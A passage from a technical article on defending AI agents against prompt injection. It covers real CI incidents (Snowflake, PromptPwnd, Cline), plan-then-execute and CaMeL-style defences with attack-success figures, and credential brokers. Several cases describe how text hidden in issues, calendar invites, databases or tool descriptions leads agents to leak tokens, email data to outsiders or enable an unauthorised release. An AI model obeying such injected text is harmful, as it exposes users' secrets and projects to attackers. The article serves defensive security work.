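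Pasting outside text into a command is an older mistake that can happen without a model. ITmedia's *人間介入ゼロで「Jiraの認証情報」が流出 Copilotが見逃した1行の改修* reports how the security company Wiz found this mistake at Snowflake, a data company, in 2026. A change to one of Snowflake's public projects had replaced a safe way of handling issue titles with one that pasted them into shell code. Five days after the flaw appeared, Wiz's research agent used it to obtain a credential for Snowflake's internal project tracker. Snowflake fixed the script the same day by restoring the old method, which passes the title to the program as data. A script should also pass a model's answer as data, even after checking it.

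### How common the flaws are

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that follows text from issues, comments and proposed changes through a script. It reports any path that ends in an agent's prompt, or in a command that uses a model's answer, unless an effective check stops strangers from reaching it. They ran it on 13,392 scripts with AI components from 10,792 projects, and it produced 519 reports. The researchers reviewed each report by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, or about one script in 27. Of the confirmed cases, 343 were previously unknown.

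The researchers confirmed the flaws by analysing the scripts, so the figure doesn't show how many attackers have exploited. It probably undercounts the flaws, since the team examined 400 warnings that other scanners had raised and theirs had not, and 13 were real. By the time of the paper, maintainers had sent 26 responses, and in 24 cases they had accepted the report or fixed the script.

Trusting the model's answer was a much more common mistake than letting an agent with tools read a stranger's text. The first occurred in 419 of the 496 cases and the second in 103, with 26 scripts making both mistakes. A developer who only removes the model's tools therefore leaves the more common mistake in place.

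Only 21 of the 1,033 reusable AI components in the study let a project restrict who may start them. The default setting seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Code component, which normally runs only for people who can change the project, appears in 5,212 scripts but accounts for 13 confirmed cases. Google's Gemini component had no such restriction, and 31 of the 244 scripts that use it were exploitable. Some of this difference may reflect what people use each component for. The restriction also doesn't keep a stranger's text from the agent when a maintainer starts it on that stranger's issue.

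### PromptPwnd and Cline

A fixed script does little to protect a project when one of its steps is an agent with a shell, as two incidents show. In December 2025, the security company Aikido published a group of these flaws under the name PromptPwnd. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported them on 4 December. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes Aikido's test of the script that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The script limited the agent to four shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on an issue.

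Those commands let the agent publish secrets, though they look reasonable for sorting issues, because it could edit a public issue and its step also held a GitHub token, a Gemini key and a Google Cloud token. Aikido tested this on a private copy with test credentials, and instructions hidden in a bug report made the agent write the credentials into the issue. The script's developers had taken care to pass the issue's text as data, which stopped the shell from running it but did not stop the model from following it. Google fixed the script within four days.

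Aikido, which sells a scanner for these flaws, found the same pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies, though it confirmed a working attack for only some of the scripts. Daelman's results also cast doubt on a remedy suggested by Wang and colleagues, which is to give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. The text still reaches the model this way. Aikido found that when a project lets anyone start Claude Code's component, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged token, even if the agent fetches the text itself.

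The Cline case went further, because someone published an unauthorised version of the software. Cline is a coding agent with more than five million users. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the project added a script on 21 December 2025 that used Claude Code to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start the script, and the agent could run shell commands. The job's token could read the project and edit issues but not change the code, and the job held no publishing credentials.

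The sorting job's own secrets looked fairly harmless, but it shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later runs, with the script that published Cline's nightly release. Someone who controlled the sorting job could put altered files in the cache, and the release job would later load and run them with its publishing credentials available. A job's blast radius therefore includes anything it can write that a more powerful job will later use.

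Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the credentials for the nightly release could also publish the main release, because software registries tie such tokens to a publisher or a package. It also reports that Claude followed the injected instructions every time the researcher Adnan Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the project.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on it until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the script within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer.

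That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though that does not necessarily mean 4,000 machines. Cline found no other unauthorised release, and the added program was not malicious, but someone could have used the same token to release a malicious one. Nobody has identified who published the release. Snyk reports suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which an attacker or another researcher may have caused.

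Saoud Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has removed the sorting scripts and says any future ones will be read-only, with no shell. Its release jobs no longer use the shared cache, and it publishes to npm without long-lived tokens. The fixed workflow described above would have left an attacker no way to exploit the agent's job, because a model that can only return a label can't write to a cache.

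### Jobs that do not fit

Closed answers do little harm to an agent's performance when it needs only a small fact from the untrusted text, as the shopping and calendar agents did. The third agent that Jacob and colleagues tested had to repair software from bug reports. In the protected version, one agent read the report and passed on only a category for the bug, the numbers of the suspect files and lines, and similar fields. A second agent, which never saw the report, wrote the repair. Planted instructions succeeded in 98.9% of runs against the unprotected version and in none against the protected one. But the protected version repaired only 45.0% of 180 real bugs, compared with 68.3% for the unprotected version. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

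Jacob and colleagues say the loss occurs because a few fields can't hold the explanations in the reports. They also needed considerable testing to find fields that worked at all. Stronger models may narrow the gap, since they can work out more from the code alone, but deciding beforehand what a reader will need to know is still hard.

Other jobs have closed answers but no fixed order of steps. An assistant that tidies a person's files might have to move documents one day and rename songs the next, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a list of hard-coded commands would lose most of the benefit of using a model. The model then has to choose the steps, but it can do so before it reads any untrusted text.

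## Letting the model write the plan before it reads untrusted text

When each request needs different steps, the model can write a script for the request, which usually comes from someone the system trusts, before it reads anyone else's text. Ordinary software then runs the script, makes the tool calls and holds the credentials. Text that arrives during the run cannot add a step because the script is already written.

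### From a list of steps to a program

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's calendar and mailbox, and the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. Other people can put text in the calendar, for example by sending invitations. An instruction hidden in an invitation could make a free-form agent search the mailbox and forward what it finds to a stranger.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain the plan-then-execute pattern with a request to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before the model reads anything, it commits to two tool calls: read today's calendar, then send an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank. The software allows only those two calls. Once the calendar data arrives, the model fills in the body. A hostile invitation can't add a search of the mailbox or change the address, but it can rewrite the whole message, for example with a false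 meeting time or a link to a fake login page.

The possible damage has shrunk from the whole mailbox to one misleading email sent to one known person. But this depends on how much the request specifies. If the user had asked to send the schedule to whoever organised the first meeting, the plan would also leave the recipient blank, and an outsider might be able to fill it in. The pattern also doesn't protect against hostile text the user pastes into the request itself.

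The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps the planning model away from untrusted text. That model sees the user's request and can choose tool calls, while a separate reading model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, connects them and stores the reading model's answers as named variables. For the schedule, the planning model directs the orchestrator to fetch the calendar, have the reading model turn it into a short list, and email the variable that holds the list. The planning model sees only the variable's name, and the orchestrator substitutes the text when it makes the call.

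The planning model can safely keep making decisions after the data arrives because no hostile text reaches it. Any answer it needs to see must be in a restricted format, such as a number. The map-reduce pattern for sorting invoices is a special case of this pattern.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the planning model writes a complete program instead of a list of calls:

```
# The planning model wrote this after seeing only the request
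events = calendar.read("today")
text   = reading_model("List the times and titles", events)
email.send(to = BOSS_ADDRESS, body = text)

# TOKENS: the software that runs these lines holds both tokens
```

A program, unlike a plain list, can repeat a step for each of 30 files or choose between two steps depending on a value. For the schedule, the protection is the same as before, since a hostile calendar entry can still change the email's text. The programming language has to be restricted, because if the model could write any code and the software ran it next to the tokens, a faulty program could open the file that holds them.

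### How CaMeL checks the data as well as the steps

A fixed program can still send a message to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a chat channel, has the reading model find Bob's email address there, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can pass off their own address as Bob's and receive the message, even though the program runs exactly as planned.

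CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. It works in five steps:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
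3. Where the program needs to understand untrusted text, the interpreter calls the reading model, which has no tools and returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). A value that the program computes from other values depends on their sources too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule for that tool. The rule is a short function that looks at the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

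In the chat example, the address carries a label showing that it came from the channel, so a rule that accepts only trusted recipients blocks the message. Another of CaMeL's rules allows a password change only if the new password came from the user.

The label for readers protects private data. A calendar event's readers are the user and the people invited to it. If a rule let an email carry private data only to people who may already see it, the schedule email would fail if the boss wasn't invited to the user's dentist appointment, even though the user asked for exactly this email. Whoever writes the rules has to decide in advance whether such a request overrides them. Such rules do stop legitimate work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL and their own plan checker both blocked the same 17.

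CaMeL prevents untrusted data from adding a path to the program, but the data can still determine which of the planning model's paths runs. If a program accepts a meeting when the reading model classifies the invitation as urgent, the sender can get it accepted by calling it urgent. The maximum damage from an attack is therefore what the program's most harmful path could do with the most harmful values that the rules allow.

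The tracking is also imperfect. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that other researchers found. The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition, especially if the program skipped the branch that would have changed the value. CaMeL also retries after a failure, so the pattern of failures can reveal private information.

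### Why a plan has to be enforced

Many agents write a plan and keep it in their text only as a guide. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how much protection such a plan gives. They connected agents to 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files, and added no defences. A model generated 100 harmless requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached. The researchers paired every harmless request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, for a total of 500 attacks on each model in each mode.

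| Model | Attack success, choosing step by step | Attack success, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

These rates are far higher than those in the Gray Swan competition, but the two tests' attacks and scoring differ too much to compare the results. Comparing the columns is more useful. A plan helped three of the four models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it made injected requests easier to recognise as off-task. Even the model that did best with a plan still carried out seven attacks in ten, and DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with a plan than without.

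If the plan only guides the model, it is just more text in the model's context, alongside any injected instructions. The model still chooses each tool call after reading them, and the harness runs whatever it chooses. If software executes the plan instead, no model can add a tool call.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests a defence of the same name, in which the planning model commits to every write (a tool call that changes something) before any model reads outside data. No attack succeeded in 7,432 attempts on eight models. When the planning model could also add writes after reading, 53 attacks succeeded. Software still checked that every recipient and amount appeared in the user's request, but an attacker could get around this check whenever the added step used only values that the user had mentioned.

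### What enforcement costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of completed tasks in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest. According to Xu and colleagues, that evaluation relied mainly on large hosted models. Three comparisons from 2026, with a wider range of models, found a much larger loss: CapLite's and those in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). All three used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains attacks.

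| Comparison | Model | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | With CaMeL | Attack success: no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
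| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so comparisons are useful only within a row. Ma and colleagues left out the office tasks, which many agents failed even without a defence because the documents were long. They also had a second model rewrite each attack over six rounds, based on how often it had worked. Xu and colleagues used one fixed attack text, and Li and colleagues averaged results over six styles of attack. All three groups have designed defences that compete with CaMeL, although Ma's and Xu's groups ran CaMeL with its designers' own code and rules.

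In every row, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, and the share of completed tasks fell by between 23 and 51 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable for GPT-4o-mini, since half of the attacks succeeded against it without CaMeL. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered task completion by 30 points and attack success by only 1.3 points. This comparison slightly understates CaMeL's benefit, because its protection against added steps doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, whereas a more persistent attacker may succeed against a model that resists these attacks. Still, someone who uses a resistant model for low-stakes work could reasonably decide against CaMeL.

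CaMeL is also slow because it may have to write and rewrite its program. In 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds per run, compared with 6.3 seconds with no defence. Xu and colleagues counted about 94,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run, compared with 28,000.

Many of the lost tasks in Xu's test came from programs that didn't run. On eight of the 15 models, CaMeL had no working program in more than 15% of runs, and on IBM's Granite-4.2-8B this happened in 68%. These failures are safe, because a broken program does nothing. Three other defences in the same test, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, have the model write a policy, a graph of permitted calls or a list of constraints, and software then enforces what it wrote. A mistake in what the model writes can let an attack through. Attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15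 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. In the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, since the larger models followed injected instructions more readily.

CapLite uses ordinary code instead of the model to decide permissions. The code works out from each tool's description which arguments decide whom or what a write affects, such as recipients and amounts, and allows the write only if the user's request states those values exactly. CapLite let through none of 13,935 attacks and used about 17,000 tokens per run, but completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks. If the amount to pay appears only in a bill, CapLite must ask the user to confirm it. Every such question counted as a failure in the test, so CapLite would complete somewhat more tasks with a user present to answer.

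ToolFence reduced task completion much less. With Qwen3-max, it completed 64.3% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, two percentage points below the undefended agent, but took 1.63 times as long. No attack succeeded. A separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls and specifies where the value of each sensitive argument may come from. Software checks every call against the list. If the agent needs a call that isn't on it, another model decides whether the request justifies adding it.

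The zeros on AgentDojo don't hold for every kind of attack. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-max on AgentLAB, where attackers spread an injection over several records that the agent reads during a long task. Attacks succeeded in 76.3% of cases with no defence, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with ToolFence. In MCPTox, which puts the attack in a tool's description, 12.3% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL's planning model has to read those descriptions to write its program, so a malicious one can compromise the plan. The user's request can compromise the plan too. When Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's checks separately, all five unauthorised calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

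### When the next step depends on what the model reads

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failed tasks came from committing to a program before seeing any data. An agent may learn only from a tool's result that it needs another tool, and a finished program can't call one that its author didn't foresee. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a reply to an email with a particular file attached. The agent may have to search the drive and look through several candidates before it knows which file to send. Another user might ask the agent to log in to a website that emails a one-time code and tells the visitor where to enter it. The agent then has to follow outside instructions to do its job.

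Some requests let outside text determine the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list at this address". A model can't plan for these before reading the list, and afterwards it can't tell the user's entries from an intruder's if both can edit the page. Ma and colleagues found that undefended agents were also most vulnerable on such requests. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the request left the action open, and in 43.3% when the request specified the action and every detail. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

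Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, but did not run CaMeL on it because that would have required writing detailed rules for each group of tasks. They cite an earlier test in which CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any model.

Undocumented tool output causes a different kind of failure. A free-form agent can look at a result and work out its structure, but a planning model has to write the code that extracts a value before it sees any results. If the documentation doesn't say whether a calendar tool returns a list of events or one block of text, the program may fail when it tries to extract an event. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output to every tool before CaMeL could do reasonably well. They regard this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

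A program can also run to the end with the wrong data. In several of the tests, one agent asked another for records from a particular machine or period, and the second agent couldn't find them and returned records from a similar one instead. The first agent's program had no step to check for this, so it continued. A planning model can write such a check into the program, but only for substitutions it predicts.

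Letting the plan grow during the run recovers some of this work. With Llama 3.3 70B, on a benchmark of injected text and poisoned memory, ToolFence completed 44.3% of tasks under attack when its reviewing model could approve extra calls, and 35.8% when it couldn't. Attack success barely changed (5.1% with approvals, 4.8% without). But in the long AgentLAB tasks, the reviewing model sometimes approved overly broad permissions because the attackers had made the malicious action look like a necessary step. This approach suits jobs where a wrong approval would be easy to undo.

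### Plans that pass from one agent to another

Developers often divide a large job between several agents, with one agent calling the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. They built one agent to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send notifications, all running GPT-5.2, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

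The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, and that agent's planning model treated the whole instruction, including the untrusted text in the summary, as a trusted request. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and to the outside address.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part is an instruction for the next agent's planning model, and the interpreter blocks it if any of it came from a tool's output. The other part holds the data as named variables, which the next agent's program can use but its planning model never receives. The variables keep their labels, so the next agent's rules still apply to them.

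They tested this on five models with 949 attacks each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded against the separate copies all worked by the same route as the one on the notification agent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, but this reflects the test's use of fixed attacks more than the model's robustness, since some attacks succeeded against every model in the Gray Swan competition.

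Planning ahead lowered task completion less for stronger models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. If the trend continues, the loss will shrink as models get better at writing programs for data they haven't seen. But these tests used only CaMeL's fixed program, without its rules about data, and a system that also enforced those rules would probably block more harmless tasks.

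### Checking a plan before it runs

Software can also examine a written plan before anything happens, which is another advantage over a free-form agent. CaMeL checks its rules only when the program reaches each call, so a program that will fail at step nine still carries out the first eight. Its rules also apply to one call at a time, while some requirements concern the whole run, such as "close every support ticket that you open".

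CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check between writing the program and running it. It turns the program into a diagram of states, roughly one for each step, with the possible moves between them. A model checker, which is a program that examines every path through such a diagram, then tests the path against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For a security team's assistant that can cut a computer off from the network, one rule is:

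AG(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires that wherever the program isolates a computer, it has already requested approval. Another operator, AF, means "eventually, on every path", and can express a rule that someone must close each ticket. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the planning model uses that path to repair the program.

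Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for this assistant. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that passed an untrusted value to a tool. The researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often real plans need it. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo rules before the run. The rest depended at least partly on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently open a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those then. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it can reject a safe plan.

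A check of this kind covers only what the rule mentions. The assistant's example of a safe plan requests approval, then isolates the computer without checking whether approval was granted. It passes because the rule requires only that the request come first. The approval tool itself therefore has to pause the program until a person agrees.

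## Keeping credentials outside the agent's reach

Some jobs still need an agent that reads outside text and then decides what to do next, because nobody can plan the steps in advance. The developer can still keep passwords, keys and tokens away from the model. In this arrangement, called credential separation, the agent can use a service but can't read the secret that opens it. This prevents theft of the secret, but the agent can still misuse the service.

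### One request through a credential broker

The usual tool for this is a credential broker, which handles the traffic that leaves the agent's sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent's code runs with limited files and network access. In the bug-labelling job, a request to change a label would go through it like this:

```
# In the agent's sandbox
TRACKER_TOKEN = "placeholder-71"        # the tracker would reject this
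request = "set the label of report 512 to crash"
request.header = TRACKER_TOKEN

# In the broker, on another machine
run = identify(request)
if request.destination not in allowed_hosts(run, "TRACKER_TOKEN"):
    refuse
secret = vault.fetch(run, "TRACKER_TOKEN")   # TOKEN: only in the broker
request.header = secret                      # replaces the placeholder
reply = forward(request)
return reply without any copy of secret
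```

The agent's program builds the request as usual and puts the placeholder in the header, the part of a web request where most services look for a credential. A network setting then sends the request to the broker instead of the tracker. The program needs a placeholder because many command-line tools won't run without a key. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, gives GitHub's command-line tool the word "dummy" as its token, and a proxy (a program that passes traffic on) replaces it with the real one. Some brokers need no placeholder and add the missing header themselves.

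The broker has to know which run sent a request, because different runs may use different secrets. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial with a small working broker, gives each run its own token for talking to the broker. The broker then checks the request's destination. If it replaced the placeholder with the real secret in every outgoing request, an attacker could make the agent send one to the attacker's own server and read the secret there. Each secret therefore needs a list of hosts that may receive it. OpenAI keeps this list separate from the list of hosts the sandbox can connect to, so the agent can visit a website without the website receiving a key. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* also offers an "unrestricted" setting for programs whose destinations nobody can list in advance, but strongly recommends a list.

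It also matters where in the request the broker makes the swap. If the broker replaces placeholders in the body as well as in the header, an injected instruction could make the agent post the placeholder as a public comment on the tracker, and the broker would swap in the real token before the comment arrived. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes a broker that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears. Anthropic's vaults replace it in both headers and body unless the owner limits them to one, and the documentation describes headers alone as the narrower choice. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, replaces placeholders in headers and web addresses but never in bodies, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*.

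Several products don't remove credentials from a service's reply. NVIDIA's proxy does not change replies, and Anthropic's substitutes credentials only in outgoing requests. A service might repeat the credential in an error message, which would then enter the model's text. The broker that joe-b-security (2026) built for a coding agent removes secrets from each request's output before it enters the session history, but a broker can search only for secrets it knows. Some services accept a stored secret and return a new session token, and Anthropic warns that this token reaches the sandbox unhidden. It advises the owner to make the exchange beforehand and put the resulting token in the vault.

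Someone who steals the placeholder gets a string that the tracker rejects. To use it, the thief would need to send a request through the broker from a run that the broker recognises. In ZenML's example, the agent can read its run's broker token, so a thief could get that too, but would still need a connection to the broker. Infisical recommends keeping brokers on a private network, because anyone on the internet could use a public one to send authenticated requests.

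An attacker who controls the agent can use the credentials without obtaining them, because the agent's requests already go through the broker. ZenML's broker adds the real token to any request to an allowed host, whatever the request does.

### How Anthropic moved the tokens out

Anthropic runs agents for other companies in a service called Managed Agents. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes how the company at first put everything in one container, an isolated environment for running programs. That container held the credentials along with the harness, the session log and the code that Claude wrote.

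A prompt injection therefore only had to make Claude read its own environment. Coding agents sometimes do this unprompted, as in the NordLayer case. An attacker who had the tokens could also go beyond the original run by starting new, unrestricted sessions and giving them tasks.

Anthropic made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox where Claude's code runs, rather than taking the more obvious step of giving the container narrower tokens. It objected that narrower tokens rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited access, and that this assumption becomes less safe as the models improve.

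In the new design, the harness runs outside the sandbox and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. For git, the system uses a project's token to copy the project into the sandbox before the agent starts, then configures git so that later pushes and pulls work without the agent handling the token. For custom tools, the login tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls one of these tools through MCP, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from the vault and contacts the service, so neither Claude nor the harness receives the credential.

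Anthropic wrote in April that it wires the git token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells git where to upload. Git normally keeps that setting in a plain file in the project folder, so if the token were there, any command in the sandbox could read it. hi120ki's security review that month, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, nevertheless concluded that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials. Later descriptions support that conclusion. According to *Managed Agents*, a developer reference file that appears to be Anthropic's, the token never enters the container, and a git proxy adds it after the request has left. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) likewise puts the tokens for GitHub projects in a separate vault. Anyone who copies the April design would be safer using the proxy.

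The April design had no vault support for command-line tools, which usually expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced placeholders for these keys. The sandbox holds the placeholder, and the real key is added to the request at the network boundary if the owner has allowed the destination.

Separating the harness from the sandbox had other benefits. Under the old design, a session was lost if its container failed, and every session waited for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. Anthropic reports that the change cut the typical wait for the first output by about 60% and the longest waits by over 90%, although a broker adds a small delay to each request. Its post gives no results of attacks on the new design. The claim that sandbox code can't read the tokens depends on where the tokens are, which a customer can partly check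 from inside a session.

### Four arrangements and what they miss

Managed Agents combines three arrangements, and OpenAI's coding service Codex uses a fourth, which makes secrets available only while the environment is being prepared.

| Arrangement | Where the secret is while the agent runs | What it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login built into a resource at setup | In a git proxy, or in weaker versions in the sandbox's git settings | Downloading and uploading one project's code | Other operations on the same service, such as opening a pull request |
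| Vault with a tool proxy | In the vault, and briefly in the proxy | Services that offer an MCP tool | Programs and scripts that contact a service directly |
| Placeholder swapped on the way out | In the vault, and briefly in the proxy | Most programs that send their key unchanged in a web request | Signed requests, databases, SSH and new tokens in replies |
| Secret available only during setup | Nowhere in the sandbox, unless setup left a copy | Installing private packages | Any service that needs a login during the job |

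Under the first three arrangements, the agent can still misuse whatever access the credential grants. The setup-only arrangement also prevents misuse, because no credential is available during the run, but it limits the agent to jobs that need no login.

A tool proxy can also hide the model provider's key, such as the one that Claude Code's file-reading tool could open on GitHub's build servers. In GitHub's service for running agents in workflows, the agent has a separate container with no secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a proxy that holds the model key and handles requests to the model, and a gateway in another container that holds the MCP credentials. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, describes a similar arrangement, adopted after an audit found keys in shell startup files, project files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read.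 Each agent now has a small proxy container beside it that holds the keys, so someone who takes over the agent can use the proxy's functions but can't get the keys.

Codex prepares a container for each task in the cloud. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes between environment variables and secrets, both of which an owner can store there. Environment variables remain for the whole task, so the agent can read them. Secrets have an extra layer of encryption and are available only to the setup scripts, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. The setup scripts have internet access, but the agent is offline by default. An owner can easily store a key as an environment variable by mistake, in which case it doesn't get the extra encryption and the agent can read it.

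Codex removes the secret, but copies made by the setup script may remain. *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a setup script that logs in to a private npm library by saving the token with npm's configuration command, which normally writes to a file in the user's home folder. OpenAI's documentation says that the container's state is saved after setup for up to 12 hours, and it mentions no step that searches the files for secrets. The agent could then probably read the token from npm's file. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved container, so colleagues' agents could also read a leftover token. The setup script should delete such files before it ends.

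Setup can also expose the secret. The private packages it installs may depend on public ones, and some packages run code during installation. Because setup has internet access, a malicious package could read the secret and send it out. The secret should therefore grant only read access to the private library.

### The Corvic experiment

Most descriptions of these systems come from the companies that sell them, and few include a test. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports one that Corvic AI employees ran on 27 September on their own product, Corvic Security Vault. Code in the product's sandbox names a connector, a record of one outside service, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service's address.

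They set out four properties that the system should have:

1. Code in the sandbox can't read the credential.
2. The vault adds the credential only to requests for the connector's own address.
3. The sandbox has no cloud machine identity that could replace the vault's credentials.
4. The owner manages all connectors in one place, where only information about the secrets is visible and never their values.

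Two experiments used 16 probes, with the expected result of each written down beforehand. One experiment used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, a public database of economic statistics. The code searched its environment variables, the system file containing the process's environment, 12 places where programs usually store credentials, and the folders where sandboxes often mount secrets. It found no credentials. Requests to the internal addresses where Amazon and Google issue machine credentials timed out after six seconds.

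A sandbox with no internet connection would have passed most of these checks, so the experiment also needed controls. The positive control was a request to GitHub that had to succeed. It did, although the code supplied no credential, so something outside the code must have added one. The negative controls were requests that had to arrive without the credential. Kenney and colleagues sent some to services that return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's service rejected another for lack of a key, even while the GitHub connector was attached.

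All 16 probes gave the expected result. A request to FRED failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address. No credential leaked, and Kenney and colleagues didn't count the failure among the 16 because they scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure. But the failure weakens the FRED experiment, since a connector that never added its key to anything would also have leaked nothing. The evidence that the vault sends keys only to the right place therefore comes mainly from the GitHub experiment. None of the probes tested the fourth property.

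The search also relied on recognisable token formats and suggestive variable names, so it could have missed an unusual key. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, which send a request on to another address, or what happens if an attacker controls the connector's own service. The results are good evidence that one vault hid one GitHub credential from ordinary searches on one day, but little evidence of how well it would protect a credential from a determined attacker.

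Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without a vault. They scored each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The ratings are their own judgments and don't come from the probes.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection from outside content | 25 | 12 |
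| A secret goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a secret in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token elsewhere | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

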